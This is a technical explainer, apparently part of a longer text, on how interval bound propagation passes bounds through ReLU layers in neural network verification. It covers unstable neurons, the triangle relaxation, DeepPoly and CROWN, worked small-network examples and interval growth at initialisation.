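# ReLU clipping and unstable neurons in interval bound propagation

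## How an interval passes through a ReLU layer

Interval bound propagation (IBP), or box propagation, computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on a neural network's outputs when its input can vary within a small region. It gives each neuron an interval, calculated from the intervals of the previous layer. The limits take little compute and are always valid, but they can be far wider than the true range of the outputs. Part of the excess comes from the layers that form weighted sums. Separate intervals don't capture how neurons depend on each other, so these layers add up widths that should partly cancel. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) layers between them turn negative numbers into zero and leave the rest unchanged, which shortens any interval that extends below zero. Researchers often count how many neurons a ReLU switches off, lets through or leaves undecided because their intervals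 span zero, but these counts may not indicate how loose the bounds are as well as they seem to.

### Input regions and the need for bounds

Most work on IBP concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, computes a score, or logit, for each class, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Someone can often change the prediction by altering every pixel by a barely visible amount. Researchers make "barely visible" precise by fixing a perturbation radius ε. The input region around an image x₀ then contains every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 8/255 lets each value move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. This region is a box, meaning that each coordinate ranges over its own interval.

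A failed attack does not prove that a region is safe. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example with a handwritten eight and ε = 0.1. They ran a gradient-based attack for 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, and the network still classified the worst resulting image as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same region found an image that the network classified as a two. Bounds cover every point in the region, so if they prove that the correct class's logit stays above every other logit, no attack within the region can succeed.

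### The two steps

Gowal and colleagues write IBP as a short recursion. Describe each interval by its centre c (the midpoint) and its radius r (half the length); its width is the full length, 2r. At the input, the centre is x₀ and every radius is ε. An affine layer multiplies the incoming values by a weight matrix W and adds a constant vector b, and its intervals have

new centre = Wc + b  
new radius = |W| r

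where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. To push a weighted sum as high as it will go, one moves each incoming value to whichever end of its interval raises the sum, so each value contributes its radius times the size of its weight, whatever the weight's sign.

The first step gives an interval for each neuron's pre-activation, its value before the ReLU, with lower bound l = centre − radius and upper bound u = centre + radius. The ReLU's output never decreases as its input increases, so the second step applies max(0, ·) to both bounds. The whole computation takes about as much work as running the network twice.

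### Three neuron states

How a ReLU changes an interval depends on where the interval lies relative to zero. A neuron is stably inactive if its whole pre-activation interval lies at or below zero, stably active if the interval lies at or above zero, and unstable if zero falls strictly inside. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses these names, which have become common.

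A small example shows all three cases. Let x₁ range over [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ over [0.1, 0.3], so that both have radius 0.1. Three neurons compute x₁ − 2x₂ plus a constant, which is 1 for neuron A, −0.2 for neuron B and −0.5 for neuron C. Before the ReLU, each neuron's interval has radius 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.3, and therefore width 0.6.

| State | Condition | Width after the ReLU | Example before | Example after |
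|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stably active | l ≥ 0 | u − l | A: [0.8, 1.4] | [0.8, 1.4] |
| Unstable | l < 0 < u | u | B: [−0.4, 0.2] | [0, 0.2] |
| Stably inactive | u ≤ 0 | 0 | C: [−0.7, −0.1] | [0, 0] |

Clipping never widens an interval. An inactive neuron loses all its width, an active one keeps all of it, and an unstable one loses the part below zero, which may be nearly everything or nearly nothing. B keeps a third of its width, but with bounds of [−0.01, 0.59] it would have kept almost all of it. It would count as one unstable neuron in both cases, so the number of unstable neurons doesn't determine how much width clipping removes.

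Authors differ on the borderline cases. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), for instance, requires l to be strictly positive for an active neuron. Both conventions give the same widths. An unstable ReLU also moves the centre of the interval, which affects later calculations. B's centre was −0.1, whose ReLU is 0, but the clipped interval [0, 0.2] is centred at 0.1.

The labels depend on the computed bounds, so a different bounding method can give the same neuron a different label. Tjeng and colleagues use this by starting with interval arithmetic and computing slower, tighter bounds only for neurons whose sign is still in doubt. A neuron is truly unstable when its pre-activation takes both signs within the input region. Every valid bounding method labels such a neuron unstable, but IBP also labels as unstable many neurons that never change sign.

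### Why widths that should cancel add up

A box stores two numbers per neuron, so it cannot represent how neurons vary together. For example, neurons A and B both rise when x₁ − 2x₂ rises, yet the box [0.8, 1.4] × [0, 0.2] contains the point (0.8, 0.2), where A is at its lowest and B at its highest. No input produces that point. If the next layer computes A − B, much of the shared variation should cancel. But the affine step uses the absolute value of B's weight when it computes the output radius, so it adds the two radii.

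Without any ReLU, A − B would equal 1.2 for every input, but IBP would give [0.6, 1.8]. The ReLU holds B at zero over part of the region while A keeps changing, so the true range of A − B becomes [0.8, 1.2], and IBP gives [0.6, 1.4]. Clipping therefore reduces the width of the IBP interval from 1.2 to 0.8 but increases the true width from 0 to 0.4. If we then subtract 0.7 from the difference, the true range is [0.1, 0.5] and the IBP interval is [−0.1, 0.7], so the next ReLU counts as unstable even though its input is always positive.

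Interval bounds can first become loose at the second affine layer. Tjeng and colleagues point out that interval arithmetic gives the best possible bounds for each first-layer neuron, because the network's inputs vary independently. The inputs to later neurons depend on the same network inputs, so they generally don't vary independently, and any looseness in one layer's intervals carries into the next.

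*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for this in networks without ReLUs. With two weight matrices, the true output radius is |W₂W₁|ε, while IBP gives |W₂||W₁|ε, which can be larger because taking absolute values first prevents terms of opposite sign from cancelling. The paper defines tightness as the radius of the optimal box, the smallest that contains every possible output, divided by the radius of the IBP box. Tightness is 1 when IBP is exact and near 0 when it is very loose. For A − B it is 0.2/0.4, or one half. In the paper's example of a small network with two inputs, the wrong class's logit minus the right one never exceeds −0.3, so the network is safe. IBP's upper bound on this difference is 0.6, so it cannot prove that the network is safe.

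Some of the lost precision is easy to recover. Subtracting the correct class's lowest possible logit from a wrong class's highest gives a loose bound on their difference, because it ignores the dependence between the two. Gowal and colleagues instead merge the last weight matrix into the comparison, so the difference becomes a single weighted sum of the last hidden layer, and terms can cancel before absolute values are taken. This recovers only the precision lost at the last layer.

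A box also loses the relationship between a ReLU's input and output. According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), IBP allows every input-output pair in the rectangle [l, u] × [0, u] at an unstable neuron, although the actual pairs all lie on the ReLU's bent line. Tighter methods keep some of this relationship. For example, linear bound propagation bounds each neuron with linear functions of earlier values, which preserves some dependencies across layers.

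### Complete verification and certified accuracy

When an IBP proof fails, the network may be unsafe or the bounds may be too loose. IBP can confirm safety but cannot tell these two cases apart, which makes it an incomplete verifier. Given enough time, a complete verifier can tell them apart because it works with the exact set of outputs.

Tjeng and colleagues do this with mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables may take only whole values. For each unstable ReLU with input x and output y they introduce a variable a, either 0 or 1, and require

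y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = x, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0, so the constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly. Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle relaxation, the smallest convex region containing the ReLU's graph over the input interval. Stable neurons don't need the variable a. For one classifier of handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, the solver found successful attacks on 4.38% of the test images and proved the rest safe.

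Branch and bound, the usual approach in newer verifiers, splits the problem at an unstable neuron into a case where the neuron is on and a case where it is off. It bounds each case separately and keeps splitting wherever the bounds are still too loose. With k unstable neurons there can be 2ᵏ cases, so the number of unstable neurons is a rough guide to how hard the exact problem may be, which is a separate question from how loose the IBP bounds are.

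Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that the prediction holds throughout the input region. Verified error is 100% minus that share. Both figures depend on the verifier and its time limit. Gowal and colleagues gave their solver ten minutes per image and counted every unresolved image as an error, so their verified errors may be too high.

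### Three ways to train

Ordinary training seldom produces networks that can be certified, so researchers change the training objective. Ideally, training would minimise the worst loss (the penalty for a bad prediction) anywhere in each input region. Computing that loss exactly is as hard as complete verification, so each method below replaces it with a quantity that is easier to compute.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly shifts every input coordinate a small step in the direction that raises the loss and moves the point back whenever it leaves the allowed region. In PGD training, the network trains on the point this search finds. A worse point may exist, so the loss there is a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

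IBP training sets the correct class's logit to its lower bound over the whole region and all the others to their upper bounds, then minimises the loss on these logits. This loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss in the region. Gowal and colleagues found that they had to start with ε = 0 and raise it slowly, and they mixed in the ordinary loss throughout.

SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), introduced by Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) in *Certified Training*, is a compromise between adversarial training and IBP over the full perturbation region. It runs a PGD attack, places a box of radius λε, with λ at most 1, around the point found, and shifts the box if necessary to keep it inside the region. Applying IBP only to this small box gives much tighter bounds, but they no longer guarantee an upper bound on the loss over the full region.

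The training method strongly affects what a verifier can prove. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, at ε = 2/255. The PGD-trained network classified 88.67% of the unaltered images correctly and withstood a strong set of attacks on 72.41%. The verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds, and the paper puts the network's certified accuracy at roughly zero. Ten images is a small sample, and a timeout does not show that an attack would succeed, so this figure mainly reflects how hard such networks are to verify. IBP training has a listed certified accuracy of 55.99% and an accuracy of 67.49% on unaltered images, while SABR reaches 63.61% and 77.86% on the same two measures.

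### Origin and present use

Interval arithmetic is much older than its use on neural networks. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) brought it into training through abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a computation on sets of values instead of single values. Later that year, Gowal and colleagues showed that carefully tuned plain IBP training could beat more elaborate methods. They cut verified error from 19.32% to 8.05% on handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, and from 78.22% to 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. This was surprising because IBP bounds on an arbitrary network are usually very loose. They attributed the result to the network adapting during training until the bounds become tight.

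In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) describes IBP as the incomplete verifier that needs the least computation and the most successful one when the training loss consists of bounds alone. Melis and colleagues put it "at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods", most of which, like SABR, combine it with attacks. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned the main methods under equal conditions. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP, which trains on a weighted sum of the PGD and IBP losses, gave the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. At 8/255 the differences were modest, and plain IBP training was still among the best when ordinary accuracy was the priority. The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list at 8/255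 is 40.39%, from SortNet, an architecture without ReLUs, compared with 35.84% for the best ReLU network.

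## Exact calculations on very small networks

One can work out by hand the true output range of a network with one or two inputs and a few neurons, and compare it with the range that a bounding method gives. One can then trace any excess width to its cause, which is hard in a network with thousands of neurons because clipping and lost dependencies act together in every layer. The first two networks here have a single input x between −1 and 1.

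### Subtracting two identical neurons

The difference network has two identical neurons. Each adds a constant b to x and applies the ReLU, and the output is one neuron minus the other:

output = ReLU(x + b) − ReLU(x + b)

The output is 0 for every x and b, so any width a method computes for it is error. Before the ReLU, both neurons have the interval [b − 1, b + 1], which has width 2, and b sets its position relative to zero.

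With b = 2, both neurons have the interval [1, 3], so they are stably active and the ReLU changes nothing. IBP computes the output interval as [1 − 3, 3 − 1] = [−2, 2], which has width 4. For b between −1 and 1, the neurons are unstable. Clipping reduces each interval to [0, 1 + b], so the output interval is [−(1 + b), 1 + b], with width 2(1 + b). With b = −2, both neurons have the interval [−3, −1], so they are stably inactive and IBP gives an output of exactly 0.

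Specialists in interval arithmetic call this error the dependency problem. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2022) also illustrates it by subtracting an interval from itself.

As b falls from 1 to −1, the box error shrinks steadily from 4 to 0. No neurons are unstable at b = 2, where the error is largest, or at b = −2, where it is zero. Two neurons are unstable for every b strictly between −1 and 1, where the error can be anything between 0 and 4. In this network, the number of unstable neurons is therefore almost useless for predicting the error, but the number of active neurons is quite informative.

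That last point depends on the minus sign. If the output adds the two neurons instead of subtracting them, their states and intervals stay the same, but the output equals 2·ReLU(x + b) and IBP's interval for it is exact for every b. An active neuron passes its full width to the next layer without adding error. Error appears in the next layer if its weights make some of that width cancel in the exact output but not in IBP's interval.

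For weights between these two extremes, the measured benefit of clipping also depends on the choice of measure. Let the output be the first neuron minus half of the second, and let w be each neuron's width after the ReLU. The true output width is w/2 and IBP gives 3w/2, so the excess is w. The excess still falls as b falls, because clipping reduces w. Tightness, the true radius divided by the IBP radius, stays at one third for every b above −1. Clipping therefore gives a large improvement in width but none in tightness, because it shrinks the true range and the IBP box in the same proportion here. In a real layer, the constants differ from neuron to neuron, and the average width depends on how the intervals are spread around zero.

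### Adding two opposite neurons

The sum network adds two neurons that switch on at opposite ends of the input range:

output = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x in [−1, 1], the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) outputs |x|, so its true range is [0, 1]. Each neuron has the interval [−1, 1] before the ReLU and [0, 1] after it. These intervals are exact, so both neurons are truly unstable. IBP adds the two intervals after the ReLU and gets [0, 2], but an output of 2 would require x to be both 1 and −1.

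Suppose a third neuron adds a constant c to this sum and applies another ReLU. Before the ReLU, its true interval is [c, 1 + c] and its IBP interval is [c, 2 + c], so the IBP interval is too wide by 1, all of it at the upper end. How much of this excess remains after the ReLU depends on c.

| c | True interval, before → after | IBP interval, before → after | True state | IBP label | Excess after the ReLU |
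|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1, 2] → [1, 2] | [1, 3] → [1, 3] | active | active | 1 |
| −0.5 | [−0.5, 0.5] → [0, 0.5] | [−0.5, 1.5] → [0, 1.5] | unstable | unstable | 1 |
| −1.5 | [−1.5, −0.5] → 0 | [−1.5, 0.5] → [0, 0.5] | inactive | unstable | 0.5 |
| −2.5 | [−2.5, −1.5] → 0 | [−2.5, −0.5] → 0 | inactive | inactive | 0 |

At c = −1.5 the neuron never switches on, but IBP labels it unstable because the bounds are loose. As a result, IBP passes an interval of width 0.5 to the next layer, although the true value is always 0. The same mislabeling happens for every c between −2 and −1. When c is below −2, as at c = −2.5, the neuron is inactive by a margin larger than the accumulated error, so the IBP interval lies entirely below zero and clipping removes the error completely.

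The ReLU acts on both ends of each interval, so only the part of the error that lies above zero survives. Error at the lower end therefore survives only if the true lower bound is positive. For example, a neuron that computes 0.5 minus the sum has a true interval of [−0.5, 0.5], while IBP gives [−1.5, 0.5], an excess of 1 at the lower end. After the ReLU both intervals are [0, 0.5], so the excess is gone. The neuron in the row for c = −0.5 passes on all of its excess, although it is also truly unstable, IBP also labels it unstable, and its IBP interval also has width 2 before the ReLU.

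IBP can also label a neuron unstable when it is always active. In the A − B example above, subtracting 0.7 gave a true range of [0.1, 0.5] and an IBP interval of [−0.1, 0.7]. Clipping changes the IBP interval to [0, 0.7], which reduces the excess width from 0.4 to 0.3. If a better lower bound had let IBP label this neuron active, the ReLU would have removed nothing, but the interval would already have been tighter.

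Unstable neurons can even be the reason that a box is exact. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, build a step function from two ReLUs, one inside the other. A simple version is

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)),

which is 0 for negative x, rises with x between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 afterwards. Let x range over [−1, 2]. The inner ReLU turns this into [0, 2], subtracting from 1 gives [−1, 1], the outer ReLU gives [0, 1], and the final subtraction gives [0, 1] again. That is the true range. Both neurons are unstable and IBP makes no error, because the inner ReLU cuts off everything below 0 and the outer one cuts off everything above 1. There is also only one path from input to output, so there are no dependencies between neurons for the box to lose.

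### The triangle relaxation

Tighter methods describe an unstable neuron by a region in the plane, with the pre-activation z on the horizontal axis and the output y on the vertical one. The ReLU's graph over [l, u], with l negative and u positive, is a bent line. It runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). Any convex region that contains this line must contain its two ends and its corner, and so must contain the whole triangle between them. The triangle already contains the line, so it is the smallest convex region that does. Its three sides give three inequalities:

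y ≥ 0  
y ≥ z  
y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The third is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together the three form the triangle relaxation, which replaces the 0-or-1 variable in the exact formulation of Tjeng and colleagues.

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, introduced these inequalities to speed up an exact verifier. The verifier searched through combinations of switched-on and switched-off neurons, and the linear description of the network let it discard many combinations early. Ehlers took the first values of l and u for the chord from ordinary interval arithmetic. The verifier could then minimise and maximise each neuron's value subject to all the inequalities, which gave tighter l and u and therefore tighter triangles, and it could repeat this for further rounds. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural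 Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out that the triangle is the best convex description of a single ReLU, but not of a whole network.

For an unstable neuron with input bounds l < 0 < u, the triangle relaxation has a base of |l| and a height of u, so its area is |l|u/2. IBP's rectangle, [l, u] × [0, u], has an area of u(u − l). The triangle therefore takes up a fraction |l|/(2(u − l)) of the rectangle, which is always less than half and is a quarter when u = |l|. The fraction approaches zero as l approaches zero, so the triangle improves most on the rectangle when the neuron is active over almost all of its input interval. As u approaches zero, the fraction approaches a half.

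For a fixed width u − l, the triangle's area is largest when the neuron is evenly split and shrinks towards zero as either l or u approaches zero. The rectangle's area keeps growing as the interval moves upwards.

DeepPoly is a form of linear bound propagation that Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) describe in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. It keeps the chord as the upper bound but only one of the two lower bounds, y ≥ 0 or y ≥ z. If it kept both, the number of combined lower bounds for a neuron in the next layer would double with every unstable neuron in its sum. The bound y ≥ 0 gives a region of area u(u − l)/2 and y ≥ z gives |l|(u − l)/2, and DeepPoly chooses the one that gives the smaller region. CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues developed separately, produces the same bounds.

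Other methods draw a lower line through the origin parallel to the chord, which gives a parallelogram of area |l|u, twice the triangle's area. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) places the triangle inside both the rectangle and the parallelogram.

### Why interval bounds cannot use the triangle

Replacing IBP's rectangle with the triangle does not change its bounds, because IBP keeps only an interval for y after the ReLU. In the triangle, the smallest y is 0, along the bottom side, and the largest is u, at the corner (u, u), so the interval is still [0, u]. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) works this out for a ReLU on [−1, 1], where projecting the triangle onto the y axis gives [0, 1], the same interval as IBP.

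The interval [0, u] is the true range of y whenever [l, u] is the true range of z, so no method could give a tighter interval. The triangle adds a link between y and z. It allows y = u only when z = u, whereas the rectangle allows y = u for every z. The link is useful only if the next layer's bounds can still depend on z or, better, on the inputs from which the network computed z.

The sum network shows the gain. Each neuron has l = −1 and u = 1, and the chords are

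ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2  
ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

The right-hand sides add up to 1 because x cancels, so the sum is at most 1, which is the true maximum. Taking the largest value of each chord before adding gives 1 + 1 = 2, the IBP bound. The two calculations differ only in when we replace x by its extreme values.

Salman and colleagues describe IBP as a linear method that stops substituting after one layer. The full method substitutes each neuron's bounds into the next layer's formula, continues back to the input, and puts in numbers only there. The substitution can also stop after going back a fixed number of layers and use the concrete intervals found at that point. Full substitution takes time that grows with the square of the number of layers, since every layer needs its own pass back to the input, while IBP needs one forward pass.

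With the sum bounded by 1, the third neuron at c = −1.5 has an upper bound of −0.5, so the method correctly labels it inactive. This result depends on using the better bound when drawing the next region. If a method instead keeps IBP's interval [−1.5, 0.5] for the third neuron and only then starts substituting, the chord is y ≤ 0.25(z + 1.5). Since z + 1.5 is the sum, y is at most 0.25, which is half of IBP's 0.5, but the neuron still counts as unstable and passes on some width. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes software that offers both procedures. The faster one takes its labels from IBP and goes straight to the final substitution. The slower one first recomputes the bounds of the neurons that IBP labelled unstable, which usually leaves fewer of them.

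### The difference network again

The triangle gives an unusually good result for the sum network because both terms, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), are convex, meaning their graphs never bend downwards. Baader and colleagues prove that for convex functions of a single variable, the triangles of the separate terms add up to the smallest convex region around the whole sum. This guarantee does not extend to a difference of two convex functions, such as the difference network.

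The output is highest under the triangle relaxation when the first neuron is on its chord and the second is on the true ReLU, which forms the lower edge of the triangle. The gap between the two is widest at the corner z = 0, where it equals |l|u/(u − l). With l = b − 1 and u = b + 1, this is (1 − b²)/2. The lowest output is −(1 − b²)/2, so the output width is 1 − b² for an unstable pair and 0 for a stable one.

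For the same network, DeepPoly bounds y below with a single line, using y ≥ 0 when b is 0 or less and y ≥ z when b is positive. Substituting back to x gives an output width of 2(1 − |b|).

| b | State of both neurons | Interval before the ReLU | Output width, IBP | Output width, DeepPoly | Output width, triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | active | [1, 3] | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | unstable | [−0.1, 1.9] | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
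| 0.5 | unstable | [−0.5, 1.5] | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | unstable | [−1, 1] | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.5 | unstable | [−1.5, 0.5] | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| −0.9 | unstable | [−1.9, 0.1] | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| −2 | inactive | [−3, −1] | 0 | 0 | 0 |

IBP's error is largest when the neurons are active, while the triangle relaxation's error is largest at b = 0, where zero is the midpoint of the interval. The triangle relaxation gives a width of 0.19 at both b = 0.9 and b = −0.9, but IBP's width is 19 times as large at 0.9 as at −0.9. The triangle relaxation's error is therefore small on both networks, while IBP's is small only at b = −0.9.

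On this network, DeepPoly does no better than IBP when b ≤ 0. Its upper line is the chord, but its flat lower line doesn't depend on x, and the output width is the same as IBP's. This is partly because the lower line is a poor choice. At b = 0, a lower line of slope ½ is parallel to the chord, so the x terms cancel and the output width drops to 1, the same as with the full triangle. The region between these two lines is a parallelogram of area 1, no smaller than DeepPoly's region, so the region with the least area doesn't always give the tightest output. α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN, uses gradient descent to adjust the slope of each unstable neuron's lower line between 0 and 1 to tighten the final bound. LeCates and Wu report that α-CROWN underlies the top two tools in the two most recent annual verification competitions.

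No choice of slope gives a smaller width than the triangle, because the triangle relaxes each neuron separately. A joint relaxation describes both outputs in one region. Since the two outputs are equal for every x, they are equal throughout the smallest convex region that contains them, so their difference is exactly 0. Mao, Zhang and Vechev illustrate this with the b = 0 case of this network.

Their paper also contains a small example in which joint relaxations fail. Let a = ReLU(x + 1) and b = ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1]. As x rises, (a, b) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The convex hull of this path also contains (1, 0.5), which no input produces. If later layers compute |a − 1| + |b − 0.5|, the true minimum is 0.5, but a relaxation that treats one layer at a time cannot give a lower bound above 0. So even the tightest convex relaxation of every layer can leave an error, and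 scaling up the output can make that error arbitrarily large.

### Exactness by neuron state

A method can be exact in the interval it gives for a neuron's output and in the relationship it keeps between the neuron's input and output. Baader and colleagues note that IBP always gives the right output interval for a single ReLU if the incoming interval is correct. However, IBP never stores the relationship between input and output. This loses nothing for an inactive neuron, because its output is always 0. For an active neuron, the output y equals the input z, and a linear method can represent this relationship exactly.

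| Neuron state | IBP | DeepPoly or CROWN | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | exact, y = 0 | exact, y = 0 | exact, y = 0 |
| Active | correct interval, no link to z | exact, y = z | exact, y = z |
| Unstable | correct interval, no link to z | chord above, one line below | smallest convex region for one neuron |

IBP is exact only on inactive neurons, while linear methods are exact on both active and inactive neurons and lose precision only on unstable ones. The number of unstable neurons is therefore a more natural measure for linear methods than for IBP. A network with no unstable neurons is a linear function on the input region, so linear bounds describe it exactly, but IBP's bounds can still be very loose, as they are for the difference network at b = 2.

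The table applies only when the method has labelled the neuron correctly. If IBP labels a truly inactive neuron unstable, the neuron's inactivity brings no benefit, as happened with the third neuron of the sum network at c = −1.5.

### A network with two inputs

With two inputs, the triangle relaxation can give loose bounds even for a sum of ReLUs. Singh and colleagues work through a network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ both lie in [−1, 1]. The first layer computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and both pre-activations have the interval [−2, 2]. In the second layer, one neuron adds these two outputs and another subtracts them, and each applies a ReLU to the result.

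For the neuron that adds, IBP gives an upper bound of 2 + 2 = 4. The two chords, (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, add up to x₁ + 2, which is at most 3, so DeepPoly's bound is 3. The full triangle has the same chords and also gives 3. The true maximum is 2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, for example, each chord equals 1.5, while the neuron it bounds outputs 1. The x₂ terms cancel, as x did in the sum network, but the bound is still not exact.

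IBP and DeepPoly correctly label all four hidden neurons in this network, with the adding neuron active and the other three unstable, but their bounds differ. The first output score is the adding neuron plus the subtracting neuron plus 1, and the second score is the subtracting neuron alone. The network always prefers the first class if the first score minus the second stays positive. The true range of this difference is [1, 3], and DeepPoly gives [1, 4]. IBP gives [1, 5] if one merges the last layer into the comparison, as Gowal and colleagues do, because the subtracting neuron then cancels before any intervals are substituted. If one bounds the two scores separately, both methods give a lower limit of −1 for the difference, so the proof fails.

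In the Luna paper, LeCates and Wu keep the IBP bounds of stable neurons on the grounds that CROWN's would be no tighter. The adding neuron is a counterexample, since it is stably active but has an upper bound of 4 under IBP and 3 under CROWN. Keeping the IBP bounds is still safe for a linear method, which replaces the neuron by y = z with either upper bound and so needs to know only that it is stably active. In IBP, however, the extra width carries into the next layer.

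## Average interval width after a ReLU layer

In the small networks above, the width a ReLU removed depended on where each interval lay relative to zero. A layer of a real network has hundreds or thousands of intervals, so researchers treat an interval's position as random and calculate the average width after the ReLU. If the centres are distributed symmetrically around zero, the ReLU halves the average width, however many neurons are unstable. In trained networks the centres tend to be negative, and the fraction removed then also depends on how wide the intervals are.

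### The factor of one half

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation interval has centre c and radius δ. The ReLU turns it into the interval from ReLU(c − δ) to ReLU(c + δ), so the output radius is

½ [ReLU(c + δ) − ReLU(c − δ)].

This equals δ for a stably active neuron, 0 for a stably inactive one and (c + δ)/2 for an unstable one.

A neuron whose input interval has centre c and radius δ can be paired with a mirror image that has centre −c and the same radius. If one of the two is active, the other is inactive, and their output radii are δ and 0. If one is unstable, so is the other, and their output radii are (δ + c)/2 and (δ − c)/2. In both cases the output radii add up to δ. When the distribution of centres is symmetric about zero, c and −c are equally likely, so the mean output radius is exactly δ/2.

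For example, take two layers in which every interval has radius 0.1 before the ReLU. In the first layer, half of the centres are at 1 and half at −1, so the output radii are 0.1 and 0. In the second layer, half of the centres are at 0.05 and half at −0.05, so the output radii are 0.075 and 0.025. The mean output radius is 0.05 in both layers, although no neuron is unstable in the first and every neuron is unstable in the second.

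The result also holds when the radii differ between neurons, as long as the centres are symmetric for each value of the radius.

### Bounds at random initialisation

*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang et al., 2021) applies this result to networks before training, when the weights are random and equally likely to be positive or negative. If the constants b are zero, changing the sign of all of a neuron's incoming weights changes the sign of its centre but not its radius, because IBP computes the radius from the weights' absolute values. The centres are therefore distributed symmetrically about zero at every radius. The argument doesn't require the incoming intervals to be symmetric about zero, which they generally aren't because a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

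The next affine layer adds up n incoming radii, each multiplied by the size of a weight. The number n is the layer's fan-in. If E|W| is the average absolute weight, the mean width grows from one layer's pre-activations to the next layer's by the factor

(n/2) · E|W|,

where the ½ comes from the ReLU in between.

Standard initialisation methods keep the size of the neurons' values stable by using weights of around 1/√n. This works because a sum of n terms with random signs grows only like √n, as many terms cancel. Interval widths do not cancel, so the sum of n widths, each multiplied by about 1/√n, grows like √n. For the common Xavier initialisation, Shi and colleagues give a growth factor of √n/4, which matches weights spread evenly between −1/√n and 1/√n. For a fully connected layer with a fan-in of n = 32,768, the factor is 45.25.

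Convolutional layers have smaller fan-ins because each neuron takes input only from a small patch of the previous layer. A patch of 3 by 3 positions with 64 values each gives n = 576 and a growth factor of 6. Shi and colleagues plot the growth in a small untrained network whose four layers have fan-ins of 27, 576, 576 and 43,264. By their formula, the last three layers multiply the mean width by 6, 6 and 52, or about 1,900 in total. Without the ReLUs' halving, the total would be eight times as large.

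Widths can also explode without random weights. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that IBP's bounds grow exponentially with the number of layers even when each layer is an orthogonal map, such as a rotation, and the optimal bounds do not grow. In two dimensions, rotating a square box by 45 degrees multiplies the IBP radius by √2. Eight such rotations return every point to its starting position, but the IBP box is then 16 times too wide.

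Shi and colleagues stop the growth at initialisation by drawing the weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation √(2π)/n. The average absolute weight is then 2/n, so the growth factor is 1. They propose this because very large initial bounds make IBP training unstable. They note that the calculation ignores batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each layer's values and can weaken the effect.

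At n = 576, the new weights have a standard deviation of about 0.004, compared with about 0.04 for the usual weights of size 1/√n. Because the new weights are smaller, the variance of the pre-activations falls by a factor of about n/π per layer. At n = 576, typical values therefore become about 13.5 times smaller with each layer, while the interval widths stay the same. Relative to the values, the intervals widen just as fast as they would with larger normal weights.

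The average interval width after a ReLU layer depends on the scale of the weights. If all biases are zero, multiplying one layer's weights by 0.1 also multiplies every interval's centre and radius after that layer by 0.1. No neuron changes state. The logits shrink by the same factor, so the predictions stay the same and an IBP proof succeeds or fails exactly as before. Two networks can therefore have identical neuron states and equally loose bounds relative to their scale, but interval widths that differ by a factor of thousands.

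The tightness ratio, the optimal radius divided by the IBP radius, does not have this problem. Mao and colleagues proved for random networks without ReLUs that tightness does not depend on the variance of the weights. They also found that, in networks with Shi and colleagues' initialisation, the loss calculated from IBP bounds hardly changed as the networks became wider and improved slightly as they became deeper, while tightness fell exponentially with depth.

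### Centres that tend to be negative

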